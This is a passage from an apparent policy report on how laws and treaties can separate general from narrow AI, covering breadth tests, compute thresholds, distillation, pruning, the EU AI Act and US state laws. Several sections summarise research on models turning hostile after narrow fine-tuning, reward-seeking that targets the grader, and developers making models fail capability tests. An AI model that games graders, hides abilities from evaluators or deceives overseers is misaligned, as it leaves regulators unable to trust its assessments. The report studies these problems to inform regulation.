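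The closest thing to a breadth test for legal use is by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they drew on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human intelligence tests. They started with 14 kinds of ability and kept the four they thought most relevant:

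- attention and search, such as finding the relevant item in a long document
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning and forming abstractions, such as working out a rule from examples
- reasoning with logic and quantities

The method starts with a bank of more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model, following written scoring rules, rates how much of each ability a question demands. One question might need little searching but a lot of logic. The AI model being tested then answers the questions. To find its score for logic, the testers group the questions by logical difficulty and discard any that are harder in some other respect. The score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike a simple average, this score doesn't make a model look able just because the test was easy.

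Burden and colleagues would then tie the levels to human performance, so that level 3, for example, would mean a question that about one person in 1,000 can answer. A few dozen people per question would be enough at the lower levels, but confirming directly that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would take something like 100,000 people. This matters less for a coverage rule, because a drafter deciding whether a model is general at all will probably set the pass mark at a modest level.

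The choice of four abilities affects who is covered. Burden and colleagues left out navigation and physical interaction with the world, and they accept that others might reasonably choose differently. Under their list, the Robot maker's models could become superb at moving around any building and handling any object without getting closer to counting as general. Their list suits an agreement about AI that can do research or write software, but it would be the wrong choice for one about robots replacing manual workers.

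They also recommend no final pass mark, which leaves much undecided. Suppose, for example, that a model gets the following scores out of 100 and counts as general if it passes more than half of the items tested.

| Task | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | Law | 85 |
| Draft a contract clause | Law | 80 |
| Find a relevant court case | Law | 75 |
| Answer a question about tax law | Law | 70 |
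| Write a short program | Programming | 55 |
| Solve a mathematics problem | Mathematics | 45 |

The items could be the six tasks or the three subjects. The model's average for law is 77.5.

| Pass mark | Counting six tasks | Counting three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Passes 5: general | Passes 2: general |
| 60 | Passes 4: general | Passes 1: narrow |
| 80 | Passes 2: narrow | Passes 0: narrow |

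With a pass mark of 60, the model counts as general or narrow depending on whether legal work is treated as four tasks or one, even if its answers are the same. Burden and colleagues note in a footnote that the choice of what counts as a task goes together with the choice of what counts as a wide range. An agreement therefore has to fix both at once. If it fixes only the pass mark, each developer will propose the grouping of tasks that gives it the classification it wants.

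The method of combining the scores also affects the result. A model that scores 90 in three of the four abilities and 10 in the other has an ordinary average of 70. Its geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is 52. Its harmonic mean, which gives low scores still more weight, is 30. With a pass mark of 50, the first two methods class the model as general and the third classes it as narrow. Burden and colleagues examine all three without choosing one. The ordinary average seems the better choice for a safety agreement, because one obvious weakness doesn't make a model harmless and a developer could easily leave one in place deliberately.

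A developer hoping for an exemption wants its model to fail a test of ability, unlike most people who sit an exam. It could train the model to refuse everything except legal questions, and the tester would then have to decide whether a refusal shows that the ability is missing. The rules for the test must also specify which tools the model gets because, as Burden and colleagues point out, a calculator or a web search can let a model do things that it could not do alone.

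Testing a model's breadth is expensive compared with estimating its training compute. The European Commission has so far kept to its simpler criterion, but has left open using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in future. A sensible compromise is to sort the clear cases by compute and output, and to pay for a breadth test only when a large model's developer seeks an exemption or a smaller model seems more capable than its size suggests.

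### Relying on the developer's stated purpose

A drafter might instead ask what a model is for. The EU does this in another part of the AI Act, which puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing. That part defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 gives providers a reason to be specific. According to Mayer Brown, a system will count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

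This works fairly well for products. To sell software for ranking job applicants, a company has to tell customers what the software does. False advertising carries its own penalties, and inspectors can easily obtain the documents.

A developer's stated purpose for a model is a poor test of generality, because the developer can change the description without changing the model. Under such a test, a general model sold as a legal system would count as narrow until the developer described it differently. The AI Act's definition avoids this problem because it applies regardless of how the developer places the model on the market.

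A promise about how a system will be used would be more useful if someone could verify it. Burden and colleagues mention technical locks, perhaps cryptographic, that would allow a general model to run only inside one particular device or product. Such a lock might justify lighter duties after release. It would not help with an agreement that restricts training, because the developer would already have built the general model and have it on its own computers.

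The one good use of a stated purpose is to hold the developer to it. An agreement could require anyone seeking a narrow exemption to list the tasks their model performs, and testers could then check a sample of tasks not on the list. If a supposed legal model turns out to be good at chemistry, the developer would lose the exemption.

### Why a fixed compute threshold ages

Better training methods, data and model designs keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If that computation falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take about 1.1×10^23 in two years and 1.2×10^22 in four. A model with the same abilities would therefore go from ten times the European threshold to just above it after two years and well below it after four.

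The threefold rate is close to a widely used estimate. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 14 months. The difference becomes large when it compounds:

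| Time for the required compute to halve | Yearly fall | 10^24 FLOP becomes, after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0×10^23 | 9.3×10^22 |
| About 7.6 months | 3-fold | 1.1×10^23 | 1.2×10^22 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6×10^22 | 1.3×10^21 |

So the invented model could slip under the European threshold after about 17 months or after nearly four years.

Newer studies have not settled on a single rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many tests and produced estimates that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the improvement it could explain depended on scale. The largest contribution came from the switch to the transformer, the design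 behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows as training runs get larger. The paper concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than previously assumed.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a low threshold such as 10^23 FLOP becomes outdated more slowly than one near the frontier. But their experiments on training methods did not cover every way to produce a capable small model. Distillation in particular lets a small model benefit from a large one's training, so relying on the slower rate would be unwise. Threefold a year is still a reasonable rate for planning, but only the first digit of the result is meaningful.

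Thresholds also become outdated because frontier training runs keep growing, so a fixed number covers more and more ordinary models. This is already happening to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass a 2023 compute threshold within months. This must be the 10^25 figure, because the 10^23 one dates from 2025. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) does list a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.

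The two ways a threshold becomes outdated call for opposite corrections. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, which will bring more developers under the rule each year. If an agreement doesn't specify which purpose its threshold serves, the parties have no basis for changing it and will probably argue for whichever direction suits them.

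Who can change the threshold also matters. The Commission can revise the 10^23 figure itself, since it appears only in guidelines. The 10^25 figure is in the Act, but the Act lets the Commission adjust it through secondary legislation. A treaty that needed every member state to ratify a new number would be much slower. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a three-year delay would let through models as capable as those that needed 27 times the threshold at the start. The parties could avoid this by agreeing at the outset on a yearly reduction, which a technical body could adjust within set limits, and by keeping a clause like the EU's for unusually capable models below the threshold.

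## How systems cross the line between narrow and general

A threshold can go out of date even if the models it covers don't change. Developers can also specialise a general model, connect several narrow models into a broad service, or train a small model on a large one's answers, so a label that was right at the first inspection may be wrong a few months later.

### Specialising a general model

The Legal-assistant firm trained the General lab's model further on contracts, court decisions and examples of good legal answers. This usually makes only small changes to the parameters, which also hold everything else the model learned. The model gets better at law and perhaps slightly worse at some other things, but it can still write a program. An instruction to turn away questions that aren't about law would hide the model's other abilities from customers without removing them.

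Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) report in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers typically make a model for one field by giving a general model further training. They also say that the most competent systems in any field are general ones, which goes too far for protein folding or weather forecasting but is about right for work done mostly in words. If drafters exempt every specialised product as narrow, they will exempt many general models.

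The European Union has a separate rule that determines who is responsible for changes to a model. The legal-assistant firm used less than 1/30,000 of the European Commission's threshold, which is a third of the original training compute, so it does not become a provider. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, compute is only an indicator, and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

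Many modifiers will not know the original model's training compute, because labs often keep it secret. If a modifier cannot reasonably be expected to know or estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Oddly, whether a firm becomes a provider can depend on whether the original lab has disclosed its training compute. Suppose a firm spends 10^25 FLOP modifying the General lab's model. If the lab has published its figure of 5×10^26, the firm is far below the limit of 1.7×10^26 and does not become a provider. If the lab has not disclosed the figure, the same work is about three times the substitute limit of 3.3×10^24, and the firm does become one. Drafters who copy this rule should make labs disclose their training compute to the firms that modify their models.

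A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But Slaughter and May add that if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

Few modifications are likely to use a third of the original training compute now, but the Commission expects more firms to qualify in future, which is consistent with the rising cost of post-training. Drafters should also decide whether successive modifications count together. If three firms modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original training compute, their combined total is 90%, though no single firm has passed a third.

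The European rule divides paperwork sensibly, since the General lab is still responsible for the underlying model. But the rule doesn't determine whether a system is narrow. The Legal-assistant firm avoids becoming a provider because it changed the model so little, and for the same reason its product still runs on a general model.

### Combining narrow parts into a broad service

Developers can also reach generality by combining narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single system with its own goals. Each service would take a limited task, use limited time and resources, deliver a result and stop. One might translate, another design circuits and a third check the designs for errors.

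Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that build new services. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, other services gather data, train a model for the job and test it. The collection can then take on new tasks much as a general intelligence would, although each part stays narrow. Drexler thought this could be safer than a single powerful agent, partly because people could inspect what passes between the parts. Michaud and colleagues cite Drexler's report for a similar hope, that an ecosystem of narrow tools would reduce the risk of losing control.

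The kind of system Drexler describes is a problem for an agreement that exempts each narrow part. A company could train twelve models, each with 8×10^22 FLOP and for one kind of work. Every model would be below the European threshold of 10^23 FLOP, although together they would take almost 10^24. A program could then split each customer's request into steps and send each step to the right model, so customers would get one broad service made entirely of exempt parts. The AI Act does not obviously cover this service, because it defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that runs on a general-purpose *model*, and this company would have none.

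The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The program that splits up requests has to understand requests about anything, and today the obvious choice is a general language model, which the agreement would already cover. Since 2019, developers have also mostly built one broad model and adapted it, rather than combining narrow ones. But if small models become able to do the coordinating well, the problem returns.

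A drafter can cover general systems built from narrow models by counting models as one system when a single request can pass between them automatically. The passing must be automatic because a cloud company may sell hundreds of unrelated narrow tools on the same web page, which does not make them a general system. Under this rule, inspectors have to check how a company's products connect, which changes more often than the models do.

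### Learning from another model's outputs

In ordinary training, a language model is given a passage and learns to predict the word that came next. In distillation, it learns to match a larger model's predictions. After "the court dismissed the", the larger model might give "appeal" a probability of 60%, "case" 25% and "claim" 10%. Training adjusts the smaller model's parameters until its probabilities are close to these. The smaller model learns more from each example this way than it would from a single correct word. Developers who cannot see the probabilities can collect the larger model's written answers and train the smaller model on those.

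How general the smaller model becomes depends largely on what the developer asks the larger one. If the questions are all about contracts, the smaller model will be a contract specialist. By adding other subjects, the company could gradually turn it into a general model without making it any bigger.

The compute can stay low throughout. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes roughly 1.8×10^22 FLOP (six times parameters times tokens), less than a fifth of the European threshold. The General lab used about 28,000 times as much to train the model that supplies the answers, but the European rule does not count that compute toward the smaller model's total.

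A drafter could instead treat any model that learned from a general model's outputs as general. Taken literally, this rule would cover nearly every new language model, because so much text on the web now comes from AI. It would need to be limited to developers who deliberately collect another model's answers for training, and it would depend on those developers keeping honest records of doing so.

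### Building strong narrow models without general training

An exemption for narrow systems is more useful if developers can build good narrow systems without first building a general one. Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial puzzle. Each example is a string of ones and zeros. A few control digits at the start indicate which of the other digits matter, and the network has to work out whether the number of ones among those digits is odd or even.

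In the main experiment, each of four easy tasks was to tell whether a different group of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hard task was to do the same for all sixteen digits together. A network that knows the easy tasks can manage the hard one because it only has to combine four answers instead of counting across sixteen digits. For example, if the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the answers are odd, even, odd and even, and two odd groups make an even total.

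Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the easy and hard tasks, 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million, while none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone did. Networks with two hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output) did better than networks with one, where 19 of 40 succeeded. This fits the explanation that an early layer solves the easy parts and a later one combines them.

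The result suggests that some narrow skills are very hard to learn without broader training, though the broader training here consisted of the four components of the same puzzle. This supports teaching a legal model to read and reason before it drafts contracts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model needs to learn chemistry or cooking. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad body of text.

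They also tried cutting narrow models out of broader ones by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They took networks that had learned two unrelated groups of puzzle skills and removed the neurons (small calculating units) that mattered least to the group they wanted to keep. The two groups often shared neurons. Even after they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skills, a little retraining often also brought back some of the unwanted ones.

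The researchers got better results by training the network further on the wanted skill before pruning, while penalising it for using many neurons. They could then prune harder, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. It is unclear how well this carries over to large models, because these networks were tiny and knew only a handful of skills.

The team's other experiments used more natural data. In one, networks had to recognise only the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numbers. Pruning a larger network produced accurate networks that were smaller than those made by distillation or training from scratch. Neither of those methods could reliably reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. In another experiment, the researchers wanted a small language model for Python code. Pruning a model with a billion parameters and retraining it on Python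 took less data, for a given size and accuracy, than distilling a new model from one with 8 billion parameters or training one from scratch.

This makes an agreement harder to draft, because the cheapest way to build a good narrow model has been to start from a general one. If an agreement banned training new general models, developers of narrow models would have to build on existing ones, and their products might fall further behind what newer general models could have made possible.

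It is also uncertain whether the Python model was narrow. After retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned models could do. A company that presented such a model to an inspector would have shown that it was smaller, but not that it was narrow.

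How general models get their abilities matters for any exemption for narrow systems. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to move the useful ones into a specialist model. If its abilities come from one general method of thinking, a specialist as strong as the general model may have to contain that method too, and would be narrow only because its owner restricted what it could do.

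### Taking knowledge out

Developers can instead try to build a general model that lacks particular knowledge. They can filter a subject out of the training data, or train a finished model to stop using what it learned about that subject, which researchers call unlearning.

Filters miss relevant documents, and a capable model can sometimes work out a missing fact from related ones. A user can also supply the missing material in a prompt or let the model search the web. After unlearning, as in the pruning experiments, a small amount of retraining may restore the ability.

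A general model would still be general if all its knowledge of virology were removed, because it could do almost everything else. It would pose less danger as a biological tool, which may justify lighter safeguards on that subject.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

A small modification can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the modification, as well as its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the modified model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

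The broad effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. The model may have learned something like "be the sort of assistant that harms people" with the original requests, but only how to write a teaching example with the changed ones.

The 20% figure comes from questions chosen to bring out the problem, and the effect varied a lot between models, so it can't be used to estimate what happens when an honest firm trains a legal assistant. The result does show that a compute limit is a poor guide to how far a modification can reach. If the model had 200 billion parameters and each example had 500 tokens, the training would take about 3.6×10^18 FLOP, around a millionth of the limit the European rule uses when a model has systemic risk and its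 compute is undisclosed.

Unlike a protein model, which does not give advice, the legal-assistant firm's model can start giving hostile advice. The firm should therefore repeat at least some general safety tests after post-training, even if it sells only to lawyers.

### Does varied training itself add risk?

Another argument for treating broadly trained systems differently concerns reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of post-training in which a grader scores a model's attempts and the model learns to do more of what scored well. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler, Braun and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during this training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many different tasks and graders. One such strategy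 is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that.

Reward-seeking can look like good work as long as the grader checks the right things. But a reward-seeking model may behave badly when it predicts that its work won't be graded, or when the highest-scoring result isn't the best one.

Training a model in more varied environments could favor general strategies over local tricks, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. With one environment, the model can spend up to 1,000 rounds practicing a trick that works only there, and just as many practicing how to work out what the grader rewards. With 100 environments, it gets about 10 rounds to practice each local trick, but it can still get 1,000 rounds of practice at working out what the grader rewards if practice in one environment carries over to the rest.

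An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, works through a fuller version. In its simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if there were more environments, provided that it scored better on average at the start and carried over between environments at least as well as the local skills did. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader does nothing for a model that does think about the grader. It also had no experiments behind it, whereas Apollo Research has tested its framework on several models and training set-ups.

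Evidence from real models is mixed. In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of RL that their grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as the users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, on a different model with different training, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that every RL run produces reward-seekers. Neither study isolates the effect of variety.

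The prediction gives some support to coverage rules that watch for broadly trained systems more closely, though less than it might seem, because careful reasoning and arithmetic also work across many environments, so variety should strengthen useful habits along with bad ones. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also prevail in a single environment if it starts with a big enough advantage or improves faster than the alternative, so labeling a system narrow does not rule it out.

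Training can also be varied without covering many subjects. A company could train a programming model in 10,000 different coding environments and nothing else. A breadth test might class that model as narrow, even though the prediction is about exactly this kind of training. Drafters who take the prediction seriously should ask developers how many RL environments they used and how different these were, instead of relying on a general-or-narrow label.

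### Classifying by origin, by remaining ability, or by both

Under a rule based on origin, a system counts as general if its developer made it by modifying, pruning or deliberately distilling a general model. Under a rule based on remaining ability, only what the finished system can do would matter. The two rules give different results mainly for pruned models and combined services.

| System | By origin | By remaining ability |
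|---|---|---|
| Legal-assistant firm's product | General | General, unless its training removed far more than usual |
| Radiology model pruned from a general one, with no other skills left | General | Narrow |
| Small model distilled on questions about everything | General, if the records are honest | General |
| Twelve separately trained narrow models working as one service | Narrow | General if tested together, narrow if tested apart |
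| Drug designer's protein model | Narrow | Narrow |

Origin is easy to check when there is a contract or a download record. Without either, technical checks may help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that researchers could identify the subject of a model's specialised training by comparing its internal activity before and after that training, even when the model was reading the start of unrelated text. An inspector with access to both versions could use this method to check a firm's account of its modification, but not to find out which other abilities survived. The main drawback of relying on origin is that it permanently covers harmless specialised models and gives developers no reason to remove abilities their products don't need.

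Testing what a model can still do is fairer to companies but costs much more. Testers would need the model itself, without the product's instructions and filters. They should also be able to retrain it by a fixed amount before scoring it, because an ability that a few hours of retraining can restore hasn't really been removed. Companies will object to handing over their models, and each new version will need another test.

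Suppose an agreement has to classify 1,000 systems, and that checking the records of a system's origin costs $2,000 while a proper test of its abilities costs $100,000. Classifying every system by origin would cost $2 million, compared with $100 million for testing them all. If every system is first labeled by origin, and only the 50 developers who want to escape a "general" label take the test, the total is $7 million.

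The combined approach looks best for a safety agreement. Systems derived from a general model would count as general until their developers showed otherwise, at their own expense. Other systems would count as narrow unless they were large or worked together as a broad service, in which case they would also need a test. The cost of testing would be a greater burden for small firms than for large labs, so the agreement might fund the first test for products with low sales.

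Any exemption should lapse when the developer trains the model on new subjects, starts collecting another model's answers, or connects the product to a general system. The last change is the easiest to overlook because it may require no training. If the Robot maker linked its warehouse robots to the General lab's model this way, a rule based only on training compute would leave the exemption in place.

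## Choosing to cover models, uses or companies

A rule about general AI can cover a model, a use of the model, or the company behind it. If it covers the General lab's largest model, the lab has duties for that model and perhaps none for its smaller ones. If it covers legal advice, the Legal-assistant firm has the duties and the lab may have none. A rule that covers the company can also apply to practices that aren't specific to one model, such as how the lab vets its staff and protects its research secrets.

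The main American state laws combine a test for the model with a test for the company. California passed the first of them, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definitions.

### California's test for models and their developers

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, uses the term "foundation model" for AI that learns from broad data, can produce many kinds of output by design and can be adapted to many different tasks. This definition is about as vague as the EU's, but the vagueness matters less because SB 53 also sets a compute threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

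The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that used 8×10^25 FLOP in pre-training and 3×10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1×10^26. The law does not make clear whether the count includes failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

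A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model and has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The compute condition excludes firms that lightly modify someone else's model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Gross revenues include sales unrelated to AI, such as advertising and groceries.

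Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using their models internally.

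For the five invented developers, the test gives these results:

| Developer | Own training compute against 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million? | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lab | 5 times the line | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Conglomerate | 3 times the line | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Drug designer | One-fiftieth | Yes | Not covered |
| Robot maker | 1/2,000 | Yes | Not covered |
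| Legal-assistant firm | 1/20,000 | No | Not covered |

A revenue test alone would have covered four of the five developers, including the makers of protein models and warehouse robots. The compute test excludes the developers of narrow systems in this example, and revenue determines only how much a frontier developer has to do.

### New York, Illinois and the lab with nothing to sell

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers as those spending more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, also counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, whatever its size.

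The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops both ideas and uses California's 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test almost word for word. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch to revenue as narrowing the group of large developers.

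Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two figures. It and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a step beyond the other two states. The audits begin in 2028 in the version set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

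Replacing compute spending with revenue made the laws more uniform, but it weakened them in one important case. Suppose a new lab raises $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion of it in a year, including $800 million on compute, and trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. It has no product and no revenue. Under New York's original rule, it would have been a large developer. Under all three current laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no plan for catastrophic risks and no regular assessment of internal use. It also doesn't need a transparency report until it releases the model.

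A lab with no customers could well win a race to build dangerous AI, and the lack of customers may even help it move faster. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford paperwork, but a safety agreement can't rely on it to identify the dangerous ones, because a lab can become dangerous years before it sells anything.

### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for covering companies, rather than models or uses, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would apply frontier rules to the few companies building the most advanced systems, and they estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The new lab above would be covered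 without having sold anything.

They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. They point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved on earlier models mainly by learning to reason before answering, and performed better when given more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering.

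They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage monitoring systems. A capable agent with no specialist knowledge of pathogens might work with a weaker model that has it, and the pair could be dangerous even if each were fairly safe alone. A rule based on examining models one at a time would miss these dangers.

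Covering companies also has a practical advantage. Companies change their models constantly, so a model-based rule has to define when a change produces a "new" model that needs a fresh report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at fixed intervals on new abilities and dangers across everything it is building, and also whenever it takes a major risky step between those reports. They compare AI developers to banks, which American regulators supervise largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a drug usually stays the same after it goes on sale.

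SB 53 already regulates companies to some extent. Whether it applies depends partly on a developer's model, but large developers must publish a plan that covers cybersecurity and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step.

### Objections to a company trigger

In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, written for California's expert group on frontier AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) favored combining compute thresholds with other measures over using thresholds based on the developer. They argued that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary widely. They acknowledged that reasoning models improve with more thinking time, but said that for any fixed amount of it, the model with more training compute still tends to do better.

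This is a good reply to the claim that compute no longer matters, but it doesn't help with stolen secrets or sabotage. Arnold and Bernardo also accept that distilled models are a problem for compute thresholds.

Spending thresholds also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and compute makes up most of the cost, a model that costs $2 billion to develop today would cost about $220 million in two years. A company could then build an equally dangerous model while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely among systems behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those systems.

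A company trigger still requires deciding which AI counts as general. The sample definition counts only research aimed at models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and excludes narrow systems. If a company near the spending threshold works on both, whether it is covered depends on how it divides shared costs. Suppose its only AI expense is a $1.3 billion cluster of chips, which it uses for both a chat model and a protein model. If it assigns 70% of the cost to the chat model, it has spent $910 million on covered research and falls below the threshold, but if it assigns 80%, it has spent $1.04 billion and is covered.

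A safety agreement would work better if it covered any group that met either of two tests, rather than only groups that met both. The tests could be training a general model above a compute threshold and spending more than a set amount on general AI. The spending test would cover a company that gets dangerous results from many smaller models, and the compute test would cover one that gets them at low cost from a large run. Caputo (2025) explains that one test seemed enough while progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, because regulators could find the important companies by tracking the resources those runs needed. Tracking those resources becomes less reliable as developers improve models in other ways.

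### Covering uses, sector by sector

A rule about uses applies to what a customer does with the AI. For example, a medical regulator would check a diagnostic tool, and a banking regulator a system that approves loans. This suits narrow systems, since one regulator can understand the whole product.

General systems are used across these divisions. A fault in the General lab's model could affect a hospital, a bank and the Legal-assistant firm on the same day. Each regulator would see only the effects in its own sector, and perhaps none would have authority over the lab that could fix the fault. Some of the worst outcomes also fall outside every sector. If someone steals a model during training, or the model deceives its developers, the harm may start before there is any customer to regulate.

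Rules on uses can also cover far more people than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Texas's HB 1709, a bill under serious consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. On a broad reading, a firm too large to count as a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose such bills, and a court might have read the text more narrowly, but it is still hard to say where a "decision" begins.

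A use-based rule for revenue sharing would require the General lab to divide its sales by purpose. If 5% of its $40 billion in sales came from medicine, a health scheme would apply to $2 billion. But a customer that pays for general access may ask about both a tumour and a tax return, so the lab would have to read and classify those requests to work out how much it owed.

Rules on uses still suit problems specific to one sector, such as biased hiring, but they are a poor way to control the general-purpose model behind those uses.

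### Two federal definitions from June 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers models and sets no compute or revenue threshold. It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' ability in cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not allow these provisions to be used as authority for a mandatory licence.

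A test of dangerous ability avoids many of the problems with FLOP thresholds. A small distilled model would qualify if it were good enough at breaking into computers. A narrow model built only for hacking would apparently qualify too, since the order does not require a model to be general-purpose. The Drug designer's model would not be covered, however dangerous it became in biology.

The main drawback is that a developer cannot check a classified threshold for itself. It has to ask, and a company that doesn't want the label has little reason to. Ball and Ramakrishnan had similarly warned that triggers based on dangerous properties discourage developers from looking for those properties. An agreement that used this kind of test would need to require testing above some easily measured size.

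The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from members of the U.S. House of Representatives, stays closer to the state laws. It uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test for large developers, but it counts a company as a frontier developer only if its group revenue also exceeds $50 million. The draft would therefore not cover the new lab with no sales. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so California's lighter duties might not apply to that lab either. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

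The draft could also cover the Legal-assistant firm, whose $400 million in sales is well above the $50 million threshold. Because the draft leaves out California's condition that the developer must itself have used 10^26 FLOP, the firm is a frontier developer if post-training the General lab's model counts as having "trained" a frontier model. The firm would argue that it only modified one. Stating in the definition whether post-training counts as training would prevent this dispute.

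### Companies that do both kinds of work

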